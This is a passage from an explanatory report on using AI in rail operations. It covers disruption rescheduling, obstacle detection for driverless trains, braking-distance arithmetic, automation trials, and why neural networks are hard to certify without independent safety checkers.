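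The pathfinders have no published results yet. The transport minister Keir Mather told Parliament on 1 June that GBRX had so far set up an advisory council, led work on the plan and launched an apprenticeship programme, with about £4 million from Network Rail in 2025–26 (*Great British Railways*, 2026). Oliver says the plan warns of a "pilot graveyard" of rail AI projects that could not cope with old systems, scattered data and the number of organisations involved.

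Outside the pathfinders, the British train operator Avanti West Coast began a one-year trial of software that helps staff write a new timetable during disruption, as Higgins (2026) reported in February in *Avanti West Coast trials world first rail timetable tool to improve reliability*. Staff enter details such as closed lines and speed restrictions. For ordinary timetabling, Network Rail promises a more automated system for its planning rules in its *System Operator CP7 Delivery Plan Year 3 update* (2026). These rules include the minimum headways that timetables must respect. An error in a headway could affect every timetable that uses it, but planners would have months to notice.

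### Who decides, and by when

An AI tool can offer options (a human in the loop), act unless someone vetoes it (a human on the loop), or act alone. The time a person has to choose or veto depends on the deadline for acting. Mussi and colleagues, discussing power grids, use the term "last time to decide" for the latest moment when an action can start and still work, and the same idea applies at a junction.

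In the example above, the signaller must set the stopping train's route by 10:00, two minutes before it arrives, or its driver will see a caution signal and brake. Suppose the software takes its snapshot at 9:57 and recommends at 9:58 that the stopping train go first. If the telephone call and the route request take a minute, the controller has to decide by 9:59.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Time to decide | If nobody responds |
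|---|---|---|---|
| AI offers options | Traffic controller, then signaller | 1 minute | Express goes first, as in the timetable |
| AI acts unless vetoed | AI, unless the signaller objects | 2 minutes | Stopping train goes first |
| AI acts alone | AI, using priorities that supervisors set earlier | None for this decision | Stopping train goes first |

In this example, a missed deadline adds two minutes of total delay if the tool only offers options, and none if the tool acts unless vetoed and its advice is good. If the advice is bad, a late veto may not help much, because once a train is close to a signal, the interlocking usually keeps the route locked for a few minutes after the signaller cancels it, in case the train cannot stop. Automatic route setting already works roughly this way, acting unless the signaller intervenes, so AI would change how the software chooses more than it would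 change the signaller's role.

When AI acts alone, people supervise the pattern of its decisions rather than each one. Mussi and colleagues describe supervisors who review the AI's performance and adjust settings such as priorities and delay thresholds. They might notice after a month that freight trains were always waiting too long, but they could not prevent any particular delay.

ADA-PMB offers options, and on busy lines the traffic controller and the signaller must both agree to one before it is carried out. Parts of the Munich–Lindau line have no separate traffic controller, so the signaller receives the advice, decides, checks safety and sets the route. This saves a telephone call but leaves only one person to notice bad advice. Digital messages will save time elsewhere too, but may make it easier to approve advice without thinking.

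People can also do most of their checking before a disruption. Taskforce Zuverlässige Bahn (2026), a German group on rail reliability, wants train companies and DB InfraGO to agree plans for common failures, covering which trains run, where they turn back and which diversions they take. Staff would activate a plan almost at the push of a button, as they already do on Munich's suburban network. An AI tool could help draft these plans, and experts would then have weeks to examine each one. But the plans would cover only failures that someone anticipated. For other failures, the taskforce wants railways to use AI support, with extra staff until that support takes effect.

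### Why a bad plan usually causes only delay

If the software requests routes through the junction for both trains at once, the interlocking rejects the second request, as it would a signaller's, and that train waits. Even a plan that is poor, biased or based on old data can't bring the two trains together, as long as every request goes through the interlocking and the interlocking works correctly. This is the main reason railways can try AI here without first proving that it is nearly always right.

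The interlocking does not prevent a series of safe moves from ending in deadlock. For example, on a single-track line with a passing loop (a short stretch with two tracks), two eastbound trains could stop in the loop, one on each track, before a westbound train comes up to the signal outside. All three moves are safe, but no train can then go forward until one reverses. Flatland's deadlocks are of this kind.

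An interlocking usually has no information about the type of train it is handling, so it may accept a route that takes an electric train onto a line without overhead wires, or a tall freight train towards a low bridge. Railways prevent this with route restrictions and staff knowledge. A planning tool needs the same restrictions in its data, because the interlocking may not reject an unsuitable route.

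### When delay becomes dangerous

The argument that a bad plan causes only delay holds only if a waiting train is safe, which may not be true in a tunnel. If there is a fire, smoke can reach a second train waiting behind the first, and evacuation is harder than in the open. A model that lets trains stop at every main signal, as ADA-PMB's does, would need an extra rule to keep them from waiting in tunnels, which is easy to add once someone has thought of it.

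Long waits are a danger elsewhere too. Mott MacDonald's *Rail safety at a turning point* cites an ORR review that found 75 incidents of stranded trains in 70 days. Twenty ended in evacuation, and in six, passengers got out by themselves. A formula that adds up minutes of delay treats one train stuck for two hours the same as 24 trains that are each five minutes late, although only the stuck train is likely to have people climbing onto the track. A steeper penalty for long waits would correct this.

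Platforms can also become dangerously crowded when trains don't come. If 40 people a minute arrive at a station and the plan leaves a 15-minute gap, 600 people will be waiting. If the plan also moves their train to another platform at the last minute, they may all hurry for the same staircase. The interlocking has no information about crowds, and the planning software may not either, so station staff need a way to tell the controller that a plan will not work.

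Advice also takes up attention. If a tool makes 20 suggestions an hour and each takes 90 seconds to read, check and discuss, they take up half of the controller's time. Suggestions may change from one minute to the next. Zieger and Richta note that where two ADA-PMB areas meet, the software may need several runs before their plans settle. A controller who telephones a signaller to reverse an earlier instruction has made two calls for no benefit and interrupted the signaller twice, perhaps during an emergency.

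The argument is weakest in degraded working, because the interlocking cannot check spoken permissions. Suppose a failed track circuit keeps a signal at red, so every driver needs spoken permission to pass it. A planning tool might treat the failure as a five-minute delay per train and keep sending eight trains an hour, which would require eight spoken permissions. Diverting half of them might add delay but would halve the chances of a dangerous misunderstanding. The tool will choose the diversion only if its designers have included a penalty for each spoken permission.

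Changing the order of trains can also make a permission the signaller has already given unsafe. Suppose a farmer asks to take a tractor across the line, as at Hockham Road, and the signaller agrees because the next train is the late express. If the software can act unless vetoed, it could then send the stopping train first, and that train could arrive while the tractor is on the line. Software that can change the order of trains therefore needs to have a record of such permissions and keep the order unchanged until the signaller confirms that the crossing is clear.

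## Driving trains and detecting obstacles

Once the interlocking accepts a route, a driver or an automated system has to drive the train along it. Controlling the speed is the easier part to automate, because ETCS already calculates the permitted speed at every point. The driver also watches for people, cars and fallen trees, which ETCS and the interlocking do not detect.

### Grades of automation

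Railways use five grades of automation (GoA) to describe how much of the driving a machine does. The grades below follow the summary in *Driving-Over Detection in the Railway Environment* (Herrmann, Chenkov et al., 2026).

| Grade | How the train runs | Human role |
|---|---|---|
| GoA0 | By sight, with no automation | Driver controls the speed and watches the line |
| GoA1 | By signals, with equipment that brakes if the driver misses one | Driver still does all the driving |
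| GoA2 | Software accelerates and brakes | Driver watches the track and takes over if necessary |
| GoA3 | Without a driver | Attendant on board handles doors and emergencies |
| GoA4 | Without any crew on board | Staff supervise from a control centre |

The grade of automation (GoA) describes how a train is staffed, not what technology it uses. A GoA4 metro may use no machine learning, and a GoA1 train could have an AI camera that warns its driver. Engineers also use the grades to describe what the equipment does during a trial, so a "GoA4 run" may have a driver in the cab, ready to take over.

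### Why metros did not need machine perception

Driverless metros mostly keep people off the track with tunnels, fences and, on many lines, platform doors that open only when a train is standing behind them. The control system then needs little more than the train's position, movement authority and braking performance, which conventional equipment can supply. Herrmann and colleagues count 64 fully automated metro lines in 42 cities by March 2018. Nuremberg's driverless underground trains carry a mechanical bracket that folds back when it hits an object on the track, so it can detect a collision but not prevent one.

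Removing the driver takes a long time, even for metros. Almost every US transit system still requires an operator on board, according to *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a* (Mcmurray, 2026). Honolulu already has a fully automated line, while projects in Washington and Los Angeles would take years to complete.

Tagiew (2023) points out in *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* that main lines run through forests and across roads, and that fencing them off like a metro would cost too much. In the EU in 2021, people struck by moving trains made up 64.5% of rail deaths, excluding suicides, and level-crossing accidents another 34.3%. All other accidents, including collisions between trains, accounted for 1.2%. Most of the remaining danger therefore comes from things that signalling does not detect, so a driverless train on an open line needs sensors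 and software to detect them.

### From sensor to brake

A typical system works in four steps:

1. Cameras record the scene ahead, lidar measures distances with laser pulses, and radar adds measurements in darkness and bad weather.
2. Software finds the train's position on a digital map and marks out the track it will take, including the space it needs on each side.
3. A neural network finds objects and sorts them into classes, such as person, car or animal. The software compares them with the map so that it does not treat a signal post as an obstacle.
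4. If an object is in the train's path, another program sounds the horn, applies the brakes or informs the control centre.

Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2026) describes a German test train that works much like this. The Czech signalling company AŽD uses machine learning for recognition and a rule-based expert system to choose the response. Even a perfect rule gives the wrong response if the neural network has classified a person as a bush.

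The second step matters more for trains than for cars, because a train cannot steer. A person on the train's own track needs an immediate warning, but someone at the same distance on the next track may be in no danger. Tagiew notes that on a curve, a small error in distance can change whether the software places an object inside or outside the train's path.

The last step needs a very low rate of false alarms. If the software analyses ten images a second and wrongly triggers the brakes once in a million images, it will cause a false alarm about every 28 hours of running. At that rate, a fleet of 100 trains, each running 15 hours a day, would make about 54 unnecessary emergency stops a day. On many trains, nobody can release the emergency brake until the train has stopped.

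### Braking distance

If a train brakes at a constant rate, its stopping distance is:

d = v² / 2a

Here v is the speed in metres per second and a is the deceleration. At 160 km/h, v is 44.4 m/s. With a deceleration of 0.7 m/s², the train needs 44.4² ÷ 1.4 metres, or about 1.4 km, to stop. A delay of t seconds before braking adds v × t metres, which is 89 metres for a delay of two seconds. Because the formula squares the speed, a train going twice as fast needs four times the braking distance.

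| Speed | Braking distance at 0.7 m/s² | With a two-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 88 m | 110 m |
| 60 km/h | 198 m | 232 m |
| 125 km/h | 861 m | 931 m |
| 160 km/h | 1,411 m | 1,500 m |

Human drivers cannot see most obstacles that far away. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) collects the published measurements. In German field experiments, drivers typically detected a person at 240 metres in daylight, a car at 300 metres and a person in a safety jacket at 400 metres. At night, all three distances fell below 60 metres.

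A driver who sees a person 240 metres ahead can stop in time only from about 66 km/h or less, even with no delay in braking. At 60 metres, the limit is 33 km/h. A train travelling at 160 km/h that starts braking 240 metres away would still reach the person at 146 km/h less than six seconds later, so sounding the horn is more likely to save the person than braking.

To stop a train travelling at 160 km/h in time, a machine would have to detect obstacles about 1.5 km away. At 1.4 km, a person half a metre wide fills about two pixels of an image that is 4,000 pixels wide and covers a 40-degree view. A narrower view gives more detail but may miss the track on a curve. At this distance, an error of 0.1 degrees in direction shifts a person's estimated position about 2.5 metres sideways, enough to make someone standing safely beside the line appear to be in front of the train. Training data is also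 a problem. Road datasets seldom include rail hazards such as rocks and fallen trees, according to *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025).

Better sensors on the train cannot help with a car behind a hill or a person who steps out at the last moment. Sensors beside the track could cover some blind spots, and AŽD's *ATO GoA3/4 in the Czech Republic* includes obstacle detection at a level crossing.

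Detecting an obstacle is useful even when the train can no longer stop in time. Tagiew considers a train approaching a stranded car at 130 km/h and braking at 1 m/s². It must start braking at least 652 metres away to avoid the car. If it starts at 300 metres, it hits the car at about 96 km/h, but anyone inside has almost ten seconds after the horn sounds to get out. Counting only avoided collisions would leave out this benefit.

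### Operational design domain

Engineers define an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is meant to work, because they don't expect a first system to handle every speed and all weather. For a train leaving a depot, the domain might be "up to 40 km/h, on these tracks, in daylight, without snow or fog". At 40 km/h, the train can stop within about 110 metres, so its sensors need far less range than on a fast main line.

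The system must also detect when conditions no longer match the definition. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe methods for this, such as statistical tests that compare new images with the training data. If fog reduces visibility, for example, the train could slow down, stop or request remote help. They point out that detecting the change is feasible but responding to it is harder, because retraining a model may also mean changing and re-validating the domain, which is slow and expensive.

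Combinations of conditions are another problem. A detector that copes with rain and with darkness may fail on a rainy night, and ten conditions that can each be present or absent give 1,024 combinations. Hunter, McDermid and Burton of the University of York prefer an "operational domain model", which starts from a list of the hazards that any system would meet in a given area. In *Insights from Railway Professionals* (2025), they argue that this suits railways because the list does not depend on the design of one train. The model makes gaps easier to spot, but engineers still have to test how the hazards interact.

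### Trials in 2025 and 2026

Recent trials have run trains without a driver's input, at low speeds or with staff ready to take over.

| Trial | Route | Speed | Grade | On board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomatedTrain, Germany | Siding to platform at the Wegberg-Wildenrath test centre | Up to 40 km/h | GoA4 | No driver |
| Dutch trial | Hengelo–Enschede, a double-track line | Line speed 125 km/h | GoA4 | Safety driver and test staff |
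| EDITA, Czech Republic | 24 km between Kopidlno and Dolní Bousov | Up to 60 km/h | GoA3/4 test vehicle | Supervising driver and passengers |

In the German project, a Siemens train prepared itself, checked its own equipment and drove to a platform. In Siemens' *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel*, a company rail executive says this proves that fully automated driving "in open rail systems is feasible". The runs are limited evidence for that claim, because they took place at a test centre at no more than 40 km/h. On Stuttgart's suburban railway, the project tested a detector in shadow mode, where it analysed real traffic without controlling the train. Digitale Schiene Deutschland and Siemens give no detection or false-alarm rates in their accounts.

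The Dutch trial ran on a faster line. Europe's Rail, the EU's rail research partnership, reports in *Results of automatically stabling* (2026) that the train completed 49 GoA4 runs between June and September 2025. It covered about 392 km in 9 hours 45 minutes, an average of 40 km/h, mostly in daylight and in dry or slightly wet weather. A centre in Utrecht could drive the train remotely if the automatic system stopped working. The trial followed a 2023 test without passengers between a depot and Groningen station. Claij (2026) mentions that test in *Siemens toont haalbaarheid van volledig autonome trein* as a forerunner of the German project. Less than ten hours of running can reveal common problems but provides almost no evidence about rare ones.

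EDITA has carried passengers much further, 3,000 km according to AŽD, which also says the train is technically ready for 80 km/h. Digital Journal reported in August 2025 that the train slowed for a hare and had once stopped for a herd of sheep. These incidents show that the detector can work, but not how often it misses an animal. Czech law still required a driver to supervise. On the first passenger run, that driver was explaining the system to reporters and forgot to press the button that confirms a driver is alert, so the train stopped automatically, according to Expats.cz's *Czechia's first driverless passenger train takes to the railways*.

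Copenhagen plans to go much further by converting its suburban network. It has ordered 226 GoA4 trains and aims for full driverless operation in 2033, according to Railway News' *Siemens, Stadler Confirm €3B Copenhagen S-Bane GoA4 Train Deal* (2026).

### What railway professionals think

The York researchers interviewed eight current and former railway professionals, including drivers, trainers, route designers and union safety staff. Each interview lasted 45 to 75 minutes. They wanted to test three common assumptions: that self-driving technology transfers from cars to trains, that railways are ready for it, and that the industry can properly measure safety.

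All the interviewees said that driving a train is basically different from driving a car, because a car driver can react to signals as they appear, while a train driver has to know kilometres in advance where the signals, crossings and stations are. Learning a route takes weeks or months. Interviewees had little wish to replace drivers and did not think the industry was ready to, but they liked technology that would help a driver read signals, such as displays projected onto the windscreen. They disagreed about safety. Drivers tended to see it as something the railway already provides if drivers do their job properly, while some administrative staff saw it as a goal nobody ever fully reaches.

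Hunter and colleagues recruited the interviewees through ASLEF, the British train drivers' union, whose members could lose their jobs to driverless trains. They interviewed only eight people, too few to represent the industry. The interviews are therefore more useful as a list of what drivers know and do than as evidence that driverless trains would be unsafe. The interviewees also generally misunderstood the Docklands Light Railway to be fully automated, although Transport for London does not class it as GoA4.

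### Teaching a system the route

*Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (2025), a follow-up from the York group, proposes giving software some of this route knowledge. It divides a journey into states, such as cruising or braking, and uses "milestones" to mark the change from one to the next. The edge of a platform, for example, would trigger the station approach.

The researchers recorded 25 runs between Swalwell Junction and Newcastle in a train simulator and collected over two million data points. Their model predicts the next control input, power or brake, from observations such as speed, speed limit and acceleration:

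Î = argmax P(I) × Π P(o | I)^w

P(I) is how common input I is, and P(o | I) is how likely observation o is when someone uses that input. The model multiplies these probabilities and picks the input with the highest result. The weight w sets how much each observation counts in the current state. A railway professional who knew the route chose the weights, giving speed 150% and acceleration 10% when the train is cruising.

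| State | Equal weights | Weights set for each state | With the previous input added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising | 65–75% | About 80% | About 90% |
| Engine check | About 65% | About 60% | About 85% |
| Braking or speeding up | About 85% | 95–99% | About 82–99% |
| Acknowledging a signal warning | About 99% | About 99% | About 99% |

The percentages measure how often the model predicted the right input. Route knowledge helped in most states, but the test did not show that the model could drive safely. An average gives equal weight to a wrong input while cruising, which may delay the train by a few seconds, and the same mistake before a red signal, which could be dangerous. The simulator also supplied the train's exact position and a perfect memory of earlier inputs, which the researchers have struggled to reproduce outside the simulator.

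They also ran a small check on real images. British drivers should be able to see a signal four to eight seconds before they pass it, which at 125 mph means from 220 to 440 metres away. A detector trained on a public railway dataset found no signals in British images taken from 400 metres. The dataset concentrates on tracks and obstacles rather than distant signals, so the result reflects the limits of the training data more than those of machine vision. Trains using ETCS Level 2 do not need to read signals.

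### How safe a driverless train should be

EU rules allow a railway to justify a new system by following an accepted code of practice, comparing it with a similar system already in use, or estimating the risk directly. In 2023, Tagiew found no suitable code for obstacle detection, so only comparison and direct estimation were left. The same detector could pass one of these tests and fail the other.

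Tagiew and Balaji argue that a human driver can serve as the benchmark for a machine. The machine would have to perform at least as well as the driver at each function it takes over, but would not have to copy everything a driver does. A driver's performance is difficult to measure, however. In a German project, 43 qualified drivers sat in simulators and sounded the horn when they saw an orange or brown cube, which appeared about 800 metres ahead on straight track. This produced 711 measurements of reaction time and distance, at speeds of up to 160 km/h. The drivers knew that cubes would appear, and some saw eight in half an hour, so they were probably more alert than on an ordinary shift. The published data also don't include the number of cubes they missed.

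Other studies give quite different results. Russian experiments found an average detection distance of 323 metres for an adult-sized target and 186 metres for a child-sized one. Japanese accident records give a median of 30 metres for fallen rocks, but these records leave out rocks that drivers saw in time. The figure a regulator chooses will determine how strict the test is.

Human drivers may set a low standard for avoiding obstacles, so a machine could match them and still hit most of the obstacles in its path. One analysis of European accident data that Tagiew and Balaji cite found that drivers could avoid about 28% of collisions with obstacles in good visibility, with a margin of error from 16% to 40%, and 12% in all conditions. Long braking distances explain much of this low rate.

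An absolute target limits how often the machine may fail, regardless of how well a human driver performs. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) use a limit of one missed obstacle per ten million hours for freight trains, which corresponds to SIL 3. If a train met an obstacle once every 10,000 hours, its detector could miss only one in 1,000. They calculate that a camera system could meet the limit at up to 120 km/h with three modules, each containing two separate detection channels. The result depends on the channels failing independently, but thick fog could blind all the cameras at once. It also covers only whether the system reports an obstacle, not whether the train can stop in time.

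A third option is to ask whether the railway as a whole stays as safe as before. Besides looking for obstacles, drivers notice buckled rails, damaged overhead wires and loads slipping off passing trains, and at South Wingfield the driver stopped short of another train after the signalling had failed. A detector that was better than the driver at spotting cars and people could still make the railway less safe if nothing replaced these other checks. But automation could also improve safety beyond the railway. One of the York interviewees pointed out that when trains do not run, some passengers drive instead, which is more dangerous. Driverless trains that prevented cancellations could therefore save lives on the roads, although a railway would find it hard to prove how many.

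Comparison with human drivers is the most practical starting point for assessing obstacle detection, because engineers can put drivers and machines through the same test. But a machine that does better on average can still fail in new ways. It might detect far more people at night and still miss an overturned trailer that any driver would recognise. Engineers should therefore report results separately for each kind of obstacle and condition, along with false alarms. Tagiew proposes plotting the distance at which a system detects a chosen share of obstacles against its false alarms per hour, so that people can see if a designer has improved one figure by making the other worse.

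### What moves to a remote supervisor

On a GoA4 train, a person in a control centre takes over some of the driver's work. This person might look at an object that the software cannot identify, talk to passengers, or drive the train slowly after a fault. Siemens Mobility and Deutsche Bahn are developing remote control for use in depots. They say they will equip an ICE 4 high-speed train to be controlled over a public 5G network.

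A remote supervisor is too slow to be the main protection against a collision. If the supervisor needs eight seconds to receive the video, understand it and press a button, a train at 160 km/h travels 356 metres before it starts to brake, on top of its 1.4 km braking distance. The train therefore has to brake by itself, with the supervisor on the loop. It takes about a minute to stop, which gives the supervisor enough time to study the pictures and warn other trains, but usually not enough time to cancel a false alarm.

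The supervisor also depends on the connection. Brejlová reports in *AŽD zkouší Starlink jako satelitní zálohu pro autonomní vlaky* that AŽD is testing Starlink satellites as a backup link for EDITA. If every link fails, the train can stop, but nobody can drive it remotely to a station. A delayed picture is harder to notice than a lost one, so the system needs to measure the delay and limit the train's speed to match.

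Staffing is another difficulty, besides how long people can stay alert while watching a screen. If each of 100 trains needs 15 minutes of help once every 50 hours, the calls take up only half of one supervisor's time on average. But a storm could drop branches in front of ten trains at once, and with one supervisor, the last train would wait two and a quarter hours for help. A railway has to have enough supervisors for such storms, which reduces the savings from removing drivers.

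### When nobody is on the train

An unattended train also needs sensors to detect a collision, because there is no driver to feel the impact, stop, look and call for help. Cameras may detect an object ahead without showing whether the train hit it.

Herrmann and colleagues tested a way to detect when a train runs over something. They fitted a freight wagon with 42 sensors and rolled it over 60 objects, including animal bones, sticks, roof tiles and pieces of steel, at 5, 10 and 15 km/h. The software had to distinguish these events from ordinary jolts, such as those at a set of points. A neural network using vibration data was right 99.6% of the time on average, compared with 85.3% and 88.6% for two methods based on fixed thresholds. Sensors near the wheels worked best. A faster train shakes more, which could make detection harder, and trains cross points far more often than they run over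 a person or animal. If the software misjudged 0.4% of points, a train that crossed 500 sets a day would report about two false collisions daily.

Other tasks need a person on the spot. A remote supervisor can speak to passengers over an intercom, but cannot put out a fire, treat an injury, clear a branch or lead people along the track. A driver can also refuse a signaller's instruction if what they see from the cab gives them good reason. With nobody on board, the supervisor has to make that judgement from the cameras and sensors the designers chose to install.

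GoA3 keeps an attendant on the train for some of this work. The attendant does not have to watch the track and can spend more time with passengers, but the railway still pays someone to be on every train. The case for keeping someone on board is much stronger on a rural main line at night, where help could be an hour away, than on a metro with stations a few minutes apart, where staff may be able to reach a stopped train quickly.

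## Checking AI output before it can affect train safety

The interlocking and ETCS limit the harm that a bad routing or driving decision can do. An obstacle detector on a driverless train has no such backup. If it misses a car on a level crossing, the train will probably not brake in time. An AI system used to detect obstacles therefore performs a safety function, and the railway needs evidence that it almost never fails dangerously.

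### Why a trained model does not fit SIL 4

Assessors of ordinary SIL 4 software rely mainly on how engineers built it, because nobody tests it for long enough to measure its failure rate. The engineers break the system's requirements down into a specification for each piece of software, then check each piece against it. Gabler and Hiremath's paper on Australian rail safety targets, *Missing the Mark?*, quotes a clause from the European software standard EN 50128 under which source code "shall be readable, understandable and testable".

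A neural network does not meet that condition, because it has no written rules to read. CENELEC's *Railway Applications*, a draft amendment of April 2026 to EN 50128's successor, EN 50716, lists four problems that engineers cannot yet be confident of solving:

- The training data must cover enough cases that a situation missing from them is unlikely to arise in service.
- Engineers cannot analyse the structure of the trained software, so they don't know how much of it their tests have covered.
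- The model may have learned something other than the intended function that happens to give the right answers in training.
- Small changes to an input, including deliberate ones, can change the output for no good reason.

Without evidence from the way engineers built the system, the railway would have to rely on testing.

### How long a test would take

Suppose dangerous failures happen at random, at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, the test must be so long that a system failing at rate λ would have at most a 5% chance of getting through it without a failure:

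e^(−λT) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ ln 20 ÷ λ ≈ 3/λ

For SIL 4, λ is 10⁻⁸ per hour, and the test takes 3 × 10⁸ hours, or about 34,000 years for one unit. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives the same figure, and 4.6 × 10⁸ hours for 99% confidence. Even SIL 1 would take 34 years. These figures assume no dangerous failures during the test. A single one raises the SIL 4 requirement to about 54,000 years.

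A fleet can accumulate the required test hours together. If each train runs 15 hours a day, 1,000 trains need about 55 years and 10,000 trains need five and a half. But the hours count only if the inputs during the test have the same distribution as the inputs in later use, and if someone detects every failure. Trains in one region all meet the same weather, so a fleet that has run through three mild winters provides little evidence about heavy snow. If a detector misses a person who then steps clear, there may be no record of the failure. Retraining the model produces new software, and the old hours may no longer apply to it.

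Ladkin describes software whose developer was sure it did not depend on GPS. When assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended. Years of records from places with good GPS reception would not have revealed this dependence.

Simulation is a good way to find failures because it can add test hours much faster than real-world testing and include scenes too dangerous to stage, such as a child on the line at night. But 3 × 10⁸ simulated hours can establish a failure rate only for the simulated railway, and it is hard to show that simulated rain affects a camera as real rain does.

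Gleirscher and colleagues propose a way to test with fewer images. They would group obstacle images that the neural network treats alike into classes, then keep drawing test images until every class has appeared and any overlooked class would probably have appeared too. This avoids counting very rare errors one by one. The method still needs a library of images in which each kind of obstacle is about as common as on the real railway, which is hard to collect for very rare obstacles.

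This difficulty predates modern AI. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody could confirm such low failure rates for complex software. Bishop, a software reliability researcher at City University, London, argues that engineers can justify stronger claims if something outside the software prevents its failures from causing accidents, and if they correct faults as they find them.

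### Letting the AI propose and a checker decide

A safety checker is an independent component, verified by conventional methods, that blocks any AI output that breaks safety rules. Only outputs that the checker accepts can affect the train. An interlocking already checks route requests in this way. This approach works best when a good answer is hard to find but easy to check.

Images are more difficult, because the statement "the track is clear" contains nothing to check. Henon (2025), in *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations*, presents a design in which the AI has to supply evidence with its answer. The French company CLEARSY developed it for the International Union of Railways. It works in five steps:

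1. A neural network receives a picture from one front camera and traces the path of the track ahead.
2. The checker receives this path and a separate picture from a second camera.
3. It looks for the edges of real rails along the proposed lines. It does not search the rest of the picture, which keeps it simple.
4. It tests the geometry. The lines must be parallel and 1,435 mm apart, the standard distance between rails, and they must not curve or slope more than a real track could.
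5. It calculates the distance to the end of the verified track. If the path fails a check, the clear distance is zero.

The safety case for this design would rest on one property, that the calculated distance is never longer than the track that is actually clear. Henon splits this into smaller claims: a path that passes the checks must be clear track, the distance formulas must be correct, the code must follow them, and the hardware must run the code properly. None of these claims concerns the neural network, and CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026) states that safety "relies solely on the controller". The network was about 90% accurate after training on only 650 images from a train simulator game.

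The design is a proof of concept. Lecomte (2025), in *Formal Development of a Safety Controller for Machine Learning Outputs*, describes work on building the checker for a safety-grade computer, but does not cover full certification. One weakness is that calculated distances become less accurate farther from the camera. With a camera that spreads 4,000 pixels across a 40-degree view, the rails are about 79 pixels apart at 100 metres but only 8 pixels apart at one kilometre, where an error of one pixel changes the calculated distance by more than 100 metres.

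A more serious weakness is the claim that any path that passes the checks must be clear. Henon justifies it by saying that only clear track can look like two parallel lines at that spacing. But a person lying lengthways between the rails, or a branch hanging over the track from one side, might leave both rails visible. The checker would then report clear track even though it was working as specified.

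### How much a checker reduces the risk

The basic calculation is:

hazard rate = rate of unsafe proposals × probability that the checker misses one

Gabler and Hiremath suggest a target for AI that requests routes of less than one unsafe request per 1,000 hours. If the interlocking wrongly accepted one unsafe request in a million, the hazard rate would be:

10⁻³ per hour × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per hour

That is within the SIL 4 limit, and testing the AI becomes manageable. Showing that it makes unsafe requests at a rate below 10⁻³ per hour takes about 3,000 hours without one, or four months for one unit.

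The hazard rate depends on how often the AI makes unsafe requests. Software that got stuck and repeated one every ten seconds would make 360 an hour, raising the hazard rate to 3.6 × 10⁻⁴. Repetition does not matter if the interlocking correctly refuses the request every time, but it does if a temporary hardware fault could let one through. Gabler and Hiremath discuss two remedies. A second, independently designed interlocking could screen the AI's requests, or a monitor could switch off the AI if the interlocking rejects more than one request in 24 hours. Switching off the AI returns its work to the signallers, which may not be safer.

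The calculation also assumes that the checker is no more likely to miss this AI's mistakes than any others. Suppose 1% of the unsafe requests came from an error in track data that the interlocking also used, so it accepted all of that 1%. The hazard rate would then be about 10⁻³ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ per hour, 10,000 times the original result. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards at once.

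The obstacle detector that Gleirscher and colleagues assessed relies on the same kind of multiplication. If each channel misses 4% of obstacles and the misses are unrelated, both channels of a module miss the same obstacle 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.16%, of the time. With three such modules and a demanding situation twice a day, the hazard rate is:

2/24 per hour × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

If one obstacle in 10,000 had such an unfamiliar shape that all six channels missed it, the rate would rise to about 8 × 10⁻⁶, more than 80 times the researchers' limit. The researchers recommend making the channels more independent by using conventional image processing in one and a neural network in the other. They would also test statistically whether both channels base their answers on the same parts of each picture. This test can reveal a weakness that the channels share on the test images, but not one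 that appears only with objects missing from those images.

### What a checker cannot confirm

An interlocking can test a route against rules because it has the request and the positions of the trains. If no sensor picks up a fallen tree, the obstacle detector reports nothing, and a checker has no detection to test. CLEARSY's design partly avoids this problem by requiring evidence that the track is clear and stopping the train without it.

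Checking whether an AI has missed an object is easier when the object has a fixed position. In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024), Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues tested a system that reads signals in a shunting yard. They gave it a map of the signals. If the train reached a mapped signal that the AI had not detected, the train had to stop. The system ignored any signal that the AI detected where the map had none. They also tried a checker that used conventional image processing, such as tracing outlines, to confirm each signal the AI detected. They ran 500 simulations of each arrangement.

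| Protection | Runs with no dangerous situation | Average distance (simulator units) | False detections passed on | Correct detections passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 6 | 500 | None |
| Checker | 63% | 221 | 0 | 2,335 |
| Map | 83% | 248 | 20,611 | 9,155 |
| Map and checker | 63% | 217 | 0 | 2,094 |

With no protection, the AI always detected a stop signal that wasn't there, and the train halted near the start, which was safe but useless. The checker rejected every false detection, but it also rejected many correct ones, so adding the checker to the map made the system more dangerous. In some runs, the AI correctly read a signal that allowed the train to proceed, then correctly read its change to stop. The checker could not confirm the second reading and rejected it, so the train continued past the stop signal.

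A refusal is therefore safe only if it withholds permission to move. When the team stopped applying the checker to stop signals, 80% of runs were free of danger, about the same as with the map alone. The remaining danger came largely from signals that the AI missed. These percentages do not predict how a real train would perform, because the team used an imperfect model and pictures sampled from videos. However, the results show how two reasonable safeguards can work badly together.

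### The cost of refusing too often

A checker that withholds permission unnecessarily will stop trains, possibly in a bad place. Gabler and Hiremath mention tunnels, bridges and steep gradients where a heavy freight train may be unable to start again. Frequent stops also mean more degraded working.

Suppose a checker examines ten pictures a second and wrongly refuses one good picture in ten. If one refusal triggered the brakes, the train would hardly move. If braking required five refusals in a row, and each were independent of the last, the train would make a false stop about every three hours. Waiting for five refusals would also delay braking for a real obstacle by half a second, during which a train at 160 km/h travels 22 metres. In practice, false stops would be more frequent, because a shadow that spoils one picture will probably spoil the next.

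Engineers therefore need to measure wrong refusals as carefully as wrong acceptances. If a checker is nearly always wrong when it stops a train, staff will want a way to bypass it. Once they do bypass it, the safety case no longer describes how the railway runs.

### Proving that the checker is correct

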